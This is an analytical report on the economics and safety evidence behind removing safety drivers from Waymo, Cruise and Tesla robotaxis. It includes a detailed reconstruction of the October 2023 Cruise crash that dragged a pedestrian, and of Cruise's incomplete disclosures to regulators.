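An estimate of h comes from a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) puts the total harm from US crashes in 2019 at $1.37 trillion. About a quarter of this is economic cost, such as medical care, lost work, damaged property and traffic delays. The rest is the value of lost life and health, based on what people are willing to pay to reduce their risk of death or injury.

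The same source gives 36,355 deaths that year, or 1.11 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.28 trillion miles of driving. Dividing the harm by the miles gives h as about $0.42 per mile. With a saving of $2.00 per mile, the break-even k is about 5.8.

A company that paid in full for the harm its cars caused could still profit from removing the driver, even if the cars were more than five times as dangerous as human drivers. It would save $200 million in wages over 100 million miles. At the break-even point, its cars would kill about 6.4 people over that distance, compared with 1.1 for human drivers, and would cause 5.8 times as many injuries.

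The result depends on the inputs, and most corrections lower it:

| Change to the calculation | Saving per mile (s) | Harm per mile (h) | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $0.42 | 5.8 |
| One remote worker for every six cars | $1.67 | $0.42 | 5.0 |
| All frontline jobs counted | $1.14 to $1.52 | $0.42 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Taxi driver's wage of $1.39 a mile, with one remote worker for every six cars | $1.16 | $0.42 | 3.8 |
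| Harm raised 30% as a rough allowance for inflation since 2019 | $2.00 | $0.54 | 4.7 |
| Company pays for every crash its cars are in | $2.00 | $0.67 | 4.0 |
| Company pays only economic costs | $2.00 | $0.10 | 20 |

The row about every crash depends on how the cost of a crash is split between vehicles. Dividing total harm by total miles spreads the cost of a two-car crash over both cars. In 2019, 14.2 million crashes damaged about 22.9 million vehicles, or 1.6 per crash, so a company that paid the whole cost of every crash its cars were in would face an h about 1.6 times as high.

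The break-even falls to about 2.3 when the calculation combines the taxi driver's wage, the remote workers, the allowance for inflation and the full cost of every crash. It stays above 1 as long as removal saves any money, because the savings will always cover the cost of some extra harm.

Real values of k may well fall inside this range. Waymo's Phoenix simulations imply a k of about 2.6, based on 47 contacts without safety drivers and 18 with them. At that value, removal would have paid on the original inputs and narrowly failed to pay on the most cautious ones. Cruise's crash rates in San Francisco imply a k of about 4, which is also below 5.8. Both estimates are based mostly on minor contacts, so they are weak guides to serious harm. Still, under the original inputs a company could have profited from removing the drivers in either case, so profitable removal is no evidence that the software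 is ready.

The formula multiplies all harm by the same k, although deaths make up only about 30% of the total and software could cause more scrapes and fewer deaths, or the reverse. The value of h covers all American roads, while robotaxis drive mostly in cities. The formula also assumes that a supervised car is as dangerous as an ordinary driver. If the supervised car caused only half as much harm, removal would pay until that harm rose 10.6-fold, which would make the car 5.3 times as dangerous as an ordinary driver.

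Companies don't normally pay for all the harm. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that private insurers cover about 54% of the economic cost of crashes, victims 23%, taxpayers 9%, and third parties, such as charities and drivers stuck in traffic, about 14%. A company's insurer passes some of the cost back to it in premiums, but the more of the cost other people bear, the more dangerous the cars can be before removing drivers stops being profitable. That is why the break-even rises to 20 when the company pays only economic costs.

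A single bad crash can cost much more than the averages suggest. Hagerty's *So Long, Cruise Robotaxi, but GM Remains “Fully Committed” to Autonomous Driving* reported a rumor that Cruise and GM settled for $8 million to $12 million with the pedestrian injured in October 2023. If removing the driver saves $2.00 a mile in wages, that settlement would equal the savings from 4 to 6 million miles, or roughly all the driverless miles GM credited to Cruise.

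The biggest omission is the chance of losing a permit, and with it the business. Let q be the extra chance per mile that removing the driver leads to a shutdown, and let L be what the company would lose. Removal then pays only while:

s > (k − 1) × h + q × L

For a company whose robotaxi business is worth $10 billion, one extra shutdown every 5 billion miles would cancel the entire saving of $2.00 per mile. Human drivers kill about 55 people over that distance. If regulators are at all likely to close a company down after a death, a large company therefore stands to lose much more from the shutdown than from paying for the harm. A company that is running out of money has less to lose, so its break-even stays close to the one without the expected shutdown loss, q × L.

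## How did Waymo, Cruise and Tesla take the driver out?

Deaths would be the best measure of how dangerous a company's cars are without a safety driver, but traffic deaths are so rare per mile that no test fleet can drive far enough to measure their rate.

Suppose the cars have a chance F of killing someone on each mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that its death rate is below F, a company needs a deathless run so long that cars with a death rate of F would manage it only 5% of the time:

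(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/F. Conversely, after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

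They also worked out the miles for harder questions and for more common events:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no events in testing | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

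The 275 million miles are a best case, because a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Even at 50% confidence, a lower standard that carmakers sometimes accept for a component, the cars would need 64 million miles without a death.

Miles with a safety driver don't count toward the total, since they reflect the combined performance of the software and the driver. Strictly speaking, a major software update also resets the count.

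At its recent pace of 33.3 million miles a quarter, Waymo's driverless fleet in California would cover the 275 million miles in about two years. But the company would be gathering that evidence after removing the drivers, while the public bore the risk. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as they learn, and warned that some uncertainty would remain whatever test methods companies invented.

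### What companies use instead of deaths

Companies partly fill the gaps in road testing with simulation. They replay the moments when a safety driver took over, as Waymo did in Phoenix, or stage dangerous situations that a test car might not encounter in years of driving. A simulator can produce unlimited miles, but their value is limited by how accurately it models people's behavior.

Minor crashes are another substitute, because a fleet can measure them within a few million miles. Using them assumes that software with fewer minor crashes will also kill fewer people, which is doubtful because the most common types of crash are not the ones that kill most people. In the national statistics that Schwall and colleagues compare with Waymo's Phoenix data, rear-end collisions make up 34% of crashes but only 5% of fatal ones, while collisions with pedestrians or cyclists make up 2% of crashes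 and 33% of fatal ones. Of Waymo's 47 real and simulated contacts, 16 were rear-end collisions, and none involved a Waymo car striking a pedestrian or cyclist. That is a good result, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about a type of crash that causes many deaths.

A company then has to decide using this incomplete evidence. It usually does so with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety case as a formal way to explain how a company decides that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human, and to present the evidence. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "this software can drive in Phoenix without unreasonable risk". Engineers break that into narrower claims, such as ones about pedestrians or brake failures, until each is small enough to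 support with a test, a simulation or an analysis.

A safety case makes a company's reasoning explicit, so that critics can challenge a particular step. It doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Under UL 4600, an industry standard for safety cases, a company can choose its own design process and safety methods. If the company also decides how much risk is acceptable, its safety case can be rigorous and still justify too much risk.

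### Waymo: three years in Phoenix, then a city at a time

Waymo made its first driverless trip on public roads in Austin in 2015. In 2017 it started carrying passengers around Phoenix with safety drivers. That fall, after about 3.5 million miles of automated driving on public roads, it began driverless tests in the suburb of Chandler. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said members of the public would be riding in driverless cars within months.

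Waymo took almost three years to open driverless rides to the general public, which it did in October 2020. It had also promised a commercial service by the end of 2018, and it met that deadline by keeping safety drivers in the cars. By early 2020 it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10% (50 to 200) were driverless.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by the end of September 2020, but only 74,000 of them without a safety driver. Waymo therefore had almost no statistical evidence of how often its driverless cars would kill people. With no deaths in 74,000 miles, the upper bound on the death rate was about 4,000 per 100 million miles, some 3,700 times the human rate. Even if all 20 million miles had counted, the bound would have been 14 times the human rate.

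Waymo limited the danger by starting small. Even if its software had been ten times as deadly as a human driver, driving 74,000 miles would have carried less than a 1% chance of a death. Waymo calls this approach "purposeful gradualism". A new driverless service starts in a small area with few trips, and grows as the cars perform as expected. This is a sensible answer to the 3/n problem, as long as the company slows down when the results are bad.

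Waymo published a fuller account of how it decides in 2025. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases new software or moves into new conditions:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Causes of each hazard, and whether engineers have reduced risks that exceed a set target |
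| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each safety requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How well it avoids crashes that other road users start, compared with a model of human behavior |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with a human benchmark |
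| Impeded progress | Wrongful stops, stranded cars and delays to other traffic |
| Rules of the road | How reliably it obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to injure someone badly, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
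| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers after release and suspend the service |

Some of these are demanding. One of Waymo's benchmarks for collision avoidance is a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, a standard many real drivers don't meet. The high-severity review checks for rare, violent situations, which are hard to assess from minor crashes.

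The main weakness is that Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not what counts as a pass. They say that industry and regulators first need to agree on the measures. Waymo compares the predicted crash rate with those of human drivers and earlier releases. No criterion requires a comparison between the new software on its own and the same software supervised by a safety driver, although Waymo showed in Phoenix that it can estimate the difference.

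Three levels of Waymo staff decide on each release. The specialist responsible for each method reports on the release and recommends targets, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. In 2020 the board consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that is running late. As further safeguards, a separate team writes the safety case and another internal reviewer checks it for bias, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

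The board weighs the twelve results together, without a formula, and a single bad indicator rarely decides the outcome. But Favarò and colleagues say, without giving dates or places, that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted an active one. This is direct testimony that safety concerns have limited Waymo's deployments.

The board can also approve a release with limits, such as a cap on the fleet's total mileage, a lower cap in cities where the software is less proven, or a rollout to a few cars at a time. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company evaluates new cities and vehicles with the same analysis it used to establish the system's initial readiness.

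After Phoenix, Waymo took its driverless service to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, among other cities, and it expanded faster in 2026. It opened the service in Dallas in February to people on a waiting list. Nearly 150,000 of them had ridden by the time Waymo opened it to everyone on August 4, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo planned to add freeway rides there later, with driverless testing as the last step before carrying passengers.

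In July, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo would remove the human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Eight weeks later, Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in three of those cities, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On October 14, it dropped the waiting lists in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio.

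Much of the evidence from Waymo's three years in Phoenix carries over to Tampa, so taking only eight weeks there was less hasty than it seems. A car that has learned to yield to cyclists in Phoenix doesn't have to learn it again in Tampa. But the weather, the road layouts and the habits of other drivers are different. Eight weeks is long enough to find common local problems but far too short to find rare ones, so Waymo is relying heavily on its experience elsewhere.

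The timing also depended on regulators. California's DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo on November 21, 2025, but Waymo then had to file with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported the final approval for San Diego in August 2026, nine months after the DMV's decision.

### Cruise: from a few cars at night to the whole of San Francisco

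GM told investors in 2017 that it would launch a robotaxi service in 2019. In July 2019 Cruise postponed the launch without giving a new date, saying the cars needed more testing.

Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, which has denser traffic than the Phoenix suburbs. The California DMV gave it a driverless testing permit in October 2020, and by that December Cruise was sending out cars with nobody in the driver's seat, though at first an employee rode in the passenger seat and could stop the car. Cruise had driven roughly 2 million supervised miles by then, based on the totals in its annual reports to the DMV. That was about a tenth of what Waymo had driven before it opened its driverless service to the public.

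Cruise began giving the public free driverless rides in February 2022. That June the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for them, the first such permission in a major American city. The permit covered about 30 cars in part of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. These limits kept the cars away from most of the city's traffic, and the low speeds made a fatal collision less likely.

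Cruise started services in Phoenix and Austin at the end of 2022 and announced its millionth driverless mile in February 2023. At 1 million miles, the 3/n upper bound on its death rate was still 275 times the human rate. By the time its service stopped that October, Cruise had driven more than 5 million driverless miles, about four-fifths of them in the last eight months.

Cruise published evidence, including a comparison of its first million driverless miles with human driving. The comparison came out in April 2023, more than two years after the first driverless tests, so it could support the expansion but not the original decision to remove the driver.

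By the summer of 2023, Cruise and Waymo wanted to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected, complaining mainly that driverless cars were stopping in the wrong places, blocking buses and driving into emergency scenes. The fire department had logged 55 such incidents that year, and the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were not ready. The companies replied that they had driven millions of miles without killing anyone, and that human drivers kill people in San Francisco every year.

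The cars had driven too few miles to show whether they caused more or fewer deaths than human drivers. A few million miles without a death are consistent with a death rate of zero, but also with one dozens of times the human rate. The city had better evidence for its complaint about interference with emergency vehicles, because a fleet meets fire engines often enough to reveal a pattern. A car that delays an ambulance can also cause a death without appearing in a crash report.

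On August 10, 2023, the commission approved both companies' requests by three votes to one. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted in favor. He said that the commission did not yet have the data to judge the cars against human drivers, but that he believed in their potential to make roads safer.

A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck that was heading to an emergency. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the department investigated.

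### Tesla: monitors for seven months, then a mixed fleet

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Its service began in Austin on June 22, 2025, with perhaps 10 to 20 Model Y cars, invited passengers and a safety monitor in each car. Musk said Tesla was being extremely cautious.

That October, Musk predicted that Tesla would have no monitors in large parts of Austin by the end of the year. Tesla gave its first passenger rides without a monitor in January 2026, using a few cars in a fleet where most still had one. Videos of some early rides appeared to show another Tesla following, perhaps with company staff on board.

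About seven months later, the rest of the fleet seemed to be running without monitors too, as Bonk (2026) reported on August 20 in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. The evidence came from Robotaxi Tracker, a hobby website that follows the fleet, rather than from Tesla. The website's founder had described two weeks of its observations to The Verge, according to *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

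Tesla had far less driverless experience than Waymo when it removed the monitors, and it relied on a different kind of evidence. Its robotaxis had driven about 250,000 miles in Austin by October 2025, but its customers had driven billions of miles with the driver-assistance software that the robotaxi software grew out of. Tesla can learn from those miles because they expose the software to a very wide range of roads and odd events. They have the same flaw as Waymo's supervised miles as proof of driverless safety, because a person was responsible for watching the road. They are also harder to interpret, because the people watching were ordinary owners rather than trained employees.

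Tesla's reported driverless mileage then grew from 380,000 miles in late July to more than 1 million by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), which also describes rapid expansion beyond Austin. Tesla was adding more than 100,000 miles a week, more than Waymo's total driverless mileage when it finished its 2020 readiness paper. If Tesla's software were ten times as deadly as a human driver, it would kill someone about every two years at that pace. The first million miles are too few to rule that out. They are fewer even than the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock require to show that driverless cars match human drivers on reported crashes.

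Tesla's fleet is still small. Texas records show 420 autonomous Teslas registered in the state, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, which cites Reuters. Forty-five of them are Cybercabs, two-seat cars that Tesla built for driverless use.

The Cybercab began carrying passengers in limited parts of Austin on September 3, 2026. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which federal safety standards generally require. Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, reported that Tesla had announced no exemption and appeared to be certifying the car's compliance itself, as American law lets manufacturers do. A day after the launch, the federal regulator NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the situation. Tesla had not said when it would charge fares. In October the company said customers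 might be able to buy Cybercabs by the end of the year, though Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argued that buyers would have no way to use them.

If a software update makes a Model Y drive badly, Tesla can put an employee back behind the wheel the next morning. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so it has to stay off the road until the software works, or run with at most a monitor on board. The more Cybercabs Tesla builds, the more it loses by admitting that the software still needs a driver.

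### Commercial pressure and delay

The three companies removed their drivers on very different evidence:

| | Waymo | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles before removal | About 3.5 million before driverless tests in 2017; more than 20 million before public driverless rides in 2020 | About 2 million before driverless tests in 2020 | About 250,000 in Austin robotaxis by October 2025, plus billions by customers using driver assistance |
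| Evidence published | Crash and simulation data in 2020; release criteria, without numerical targets, in 2025 | Comparison with human drivers in 2023, after a million driverless miles | Mostly mileage totals |
| Permission needed | Arizona: no permit. California: DMV and Public Utilities Commission | California: DMV and Public Utilities Commission | Texas: no driverless permit in January 2026; state authorization required later that year |
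| Statements on cost | Release criteria do not include it | GM: from about $3 a mile with a driver to $1 without | Musk in 2024: about 20 cents a mile to run a Cybercab |
| Statements on timing | In 2017, public driverless rides within months; they came in 2020 | Service in 2019; paid driverless rides came in 2022 | No monitors in much of Austin by the end of 2025; the whole fleet took until about August 2026 |

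The clearest sign of commercial pressure is Cruise's contract with the SoftBank Vision Fund, a technology investor. In 2018 the fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $900 million paid at the start and $1.35 billion once the cars were ready for commercial deployment. When Cruise opened its driverless rides to the public in February 2022, it announced that this had triggered the second payment. GM bought SoftBank's stake the next month and supplied the $1.35 billion itself.

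By the time it launched, Cruise had been testing without drivers for 14 months and had the DMV's approval, so the contract doesn't prove that it launched too early. But the people who judged whether the cars were ready worked for a company that stood to receive $1.35 billion if they said yes. GM added to the pressure by telling investors that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030, while it was losing more than $1 billion a year.

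Musk also has a personal incentive to remove the monitors. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan whose goals include one million robotaxis in commercial operation, and the first rides without monitors came 11 weeks later. The plan is a weak explanation for the timing, since removing monitors a few months early does little to get a company from a few hundred cars to a million. But it does reward Musk for building a large fleet, and Tesla can't afford to put monitors in one.

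There is less evidence that deadlines decided when Waymo removed its drivers. In 2018 it had a public deadline and could have impressed investors by removing the drivers, but it launched with them still in place. Alphabet's wealth probably helped, because it could cover years of losses while Waymo waited. Waymo's expansion in 2026 is harder to judge. Opening several cities within a few months is consistent with careful engineering, once the software was good enough, but also with a race for market share.

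All three companies ran behind schedule. Cruise gave up its 2019 launch, and Tesla kept monitors in most of its cars for months after Musk had predicted they would be gone. This is some evidence that the companies didn't remove drivers as soon as they could save the wages, but a missed forecast is weak evidence of caution when the forecast was wildly optimistic. A company may also delay removing drivers because its cars often get stuck, which annoys customers and requires field crews, or because it lacks a permit.

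Waymo's blocked deployments are better evidence, because Favarò and colleagues tie the decision to a particular safety event. The evidence would be stronger still if Waymo published the targets it set beforehand, the results, and how long each launch was delayed. Cruise and Tesla have published nothing comparable about their decisions to remove the driver.

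## What happened when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023?

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Less than two months earlier, California had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise halted its driverless service after the crash and never restarted it.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the state's Public Utilities Commission, with many technical passages blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines and drew his own conclusions. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

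### The crash

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a Cruise car with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver had just pulled away from a red light, side by side, and were crossing Market Street. On the far side of the intersection, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

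| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands the brakes | 19.1 mph |
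| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The police concluded that this driver was the most at fault, and cited the woman as well.

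### What the software got wrong

The problem was in the car's design, and it began before anyone was hurt. Exponent found no broken sensor and no software that failed to run as its engineers intended. The car had tracked the woman for half a minute, and 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its predictions of her path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other.

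The car had also more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The law also lets them take "any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe, so it is debatable whether the car violated it. Either way, the extra speed left the car less time to react to anything unexpected.

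Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the software began to lose track of the woman. It last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and when the car braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object in its path. The software commanded the brakes about half a second after she landed, faster than a person could have, but braking slowed the car by only half a mile an hour before impact.

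Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed at that same moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had to react instantly. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, so a computer that treated that collision as an emergency should have had time to stop. Exponent says the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the automated driving system had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with its own 0.78-second figure.

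The car then dragged the woman because it misjudged where it had hit her. Just before impact, she was so close that the car's lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg. The collision-detection software therefore used the wrong position for her and recorded a hit on the side of the car instead of the front. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal hit, but Cruise had programmed it to respond to a side hit by pulling over in the outermost lane and reaching a minimal risk condition there.

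The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another.

A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time the car was moving. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified them. One wheel then spun against her while the others turned normally. According to Luu, a software blogger who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car misdiagnosed this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped. The error probably saved her from worse injuries, because the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over.

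### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona, and they saw the crash almost as it happened. Koopman estimates they connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman. Cruise's notes from interviews the following week support his estimate. One assistant described seeing her "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over. But Luu quotes a message from Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, saying the car had moved one or two lengths before remote staff connected. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two assistants only after Cruise's layoffs, and neither gave it an interview.

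On either account, remote assistants almost certainly couldn't have prevented the dragging, because it began 1.83 seconds after the impact, before anyone had connected. If they connected at five seconds, they had only 0.8 seconds before the car began to stop by itself. To shorten the dragging much, an assistant would have had to connect sooner, make sense of slightly delayed video and send a stop command almost immediately. Cruise told the DMV that the car had moved on its own and that remote staff gave input only after its final stop.

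Remote assistants might have prevented the dragging if Cruise had designed the car to wait for them. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision, even if the car blocks traffic. In this crash, even a half-minute wait would have given an assistant time to look at the video and keep the car where it was.

The assistants also had information that Cruise's managers needed, but Cruise didn't interview them until October 10 and 12. Twenty minutes after the crash, the company's incident team labeled it minor, and it took almost two more hours to raise it to the most serious level. The first clear internal message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., when Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked it out from the remote center's data. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called emergency services. A bystander called 911, and firefighters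 lifted the car off the woman with heavy rescue tools.

### Would a safety driver have prevented it?

We can only infer from the timings whether a safety driver would have changed the outcome. A safety driver in the Cruise car could not have prevented the Nissan from hitting the pedestrian.

The Cruise car's first impact with the woman was probably too sudden for most safety drivers to avoid. Exponent assumes that drivers take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who reacted to the Nissan hitting her would have had to brake within about 2.1 seconds to miss her. The fastest drivers in that range would barely have managed it.

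Exponent is more pessimistic because it adds 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking to the reaction time and compares the total with the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot, so the comparison makes the task look harder than it was.

Koopman is more optimistic. He thinks a safety driver could have started braking when the woman got stuck in the next lane with a car coming at her, which would have allowed up to 4.7 seconds to slow down. A careful driver might well have done that, but one who had watched the software handle thousands of crosswalks might not have, especially as the woman had already cleared the Cruise car's lane. Even late braking could have softened the impact.

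But a safety driver would very probably have helped with the dragging. Exponent says that an alert driver would have known the robotaxi had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A driver would have had 4.7 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian to press the brake before the robotaxi moved again.

A distracted driver would probably have helped too, because the Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a wheel and braked hard. If a driver had looked up only at the impact and taken three seconds to brake, the car would have dragged her for 1.2 seconds before the driver intervened, instead of for seven seconds. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the safety driver had to notice a hazard in advance to help.

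### What Cruise told regulators and the press

By the time Cruise met its regulators on October 3, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The company also had a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras that showed it. Cruise planned to play the video and answer questions without bringing up the dragging. Wood played the video from his home computer, over an internet connection that kept failing.

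| Audience | What Cruise showed or said on October 3 | When it got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video with connection problems; no mention of the dragging | October 3, with interruptions |
| NHTSA | Video that cut out after the first impact; no mention of the dragging | October 3, about three hours after the meeting |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed video; no mention of the dragging | October 13 |
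| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times; Cruise confirmed the movement when they asked | October 3, in the meeting |
| Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | October 19 |
| Reporters | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her, and a statement that it stopped immediately afterwards | Not from Cruise that month; a blog post described the dragging on October 24 |

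The sharpest dispute was with the DMV, over how much of the video Cruise had shown it. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the second movement from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered Wood playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer didn't establish which version he had played. Quinn Emanuel thinks he probably played or tried to play the full version, but considers the question irrelevant because nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged a woman 20 feet.

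Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, whose Standing General Order requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal drafted the one-day report without knowing about the dragging, and a deputy general counsel who did know approved it. In the ten-day report, Cruise said there were no updates. It added the dragging in the third report, in November, after GM pressed it to. But NHTSA already had the full video when the one-day report arrived.

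Cruise told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop. Its staff did not know this was false when they wrote it. At 6:45 on the morning of October 3, Cruise's senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to change the company's public statement. The communications team kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon, though its senior members now knew the truth. When Forbes asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise chose not to answer.

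Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. Luu writes that when West told other leaders the car had moved after the crash, Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. He thought the simulation "might be quite powerful".

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it for city officials the same afternoon, so a plan to hide it from the DMV seems unlikely. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to government.

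Some of the evidence is harder to excuse. Notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA record deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick calling the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". After the DMV meeting, in a message that Luu reproduces, she wrote that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". Two employees recalled hearing that colleagues felt lucky the DMV hadn't noticed.

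Quinn Emanuel was also working for Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview the regulators. Most likely, Cruise had no plan to hide the dragging at first, but some of its staff realized the regulators had missed it and didn't correct them.

Luu thinks the conduct that the lawyers condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most big technology companies. That may explain why Cruise's staff saw the conduct as acceptable. But industry practice is a poor standard for a company whose permission to run cars without drivers depends on regulators knowing how those cars behave in a crash.

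Federal prosecutors later judged the written reports more harshly. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

### Suspension and closure

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended both of the permits that let Cruise run cars without safety drivers, one for commercial service and one for testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds:

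- The cars were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
- Its acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Public safety required an immediate suspension.

The DMV acted because of both the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it. It left in place Cruise's permit to test with safety drivers, so the company could still test its cars, but only with a driver aboard.

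Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. In November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still after the October crash.

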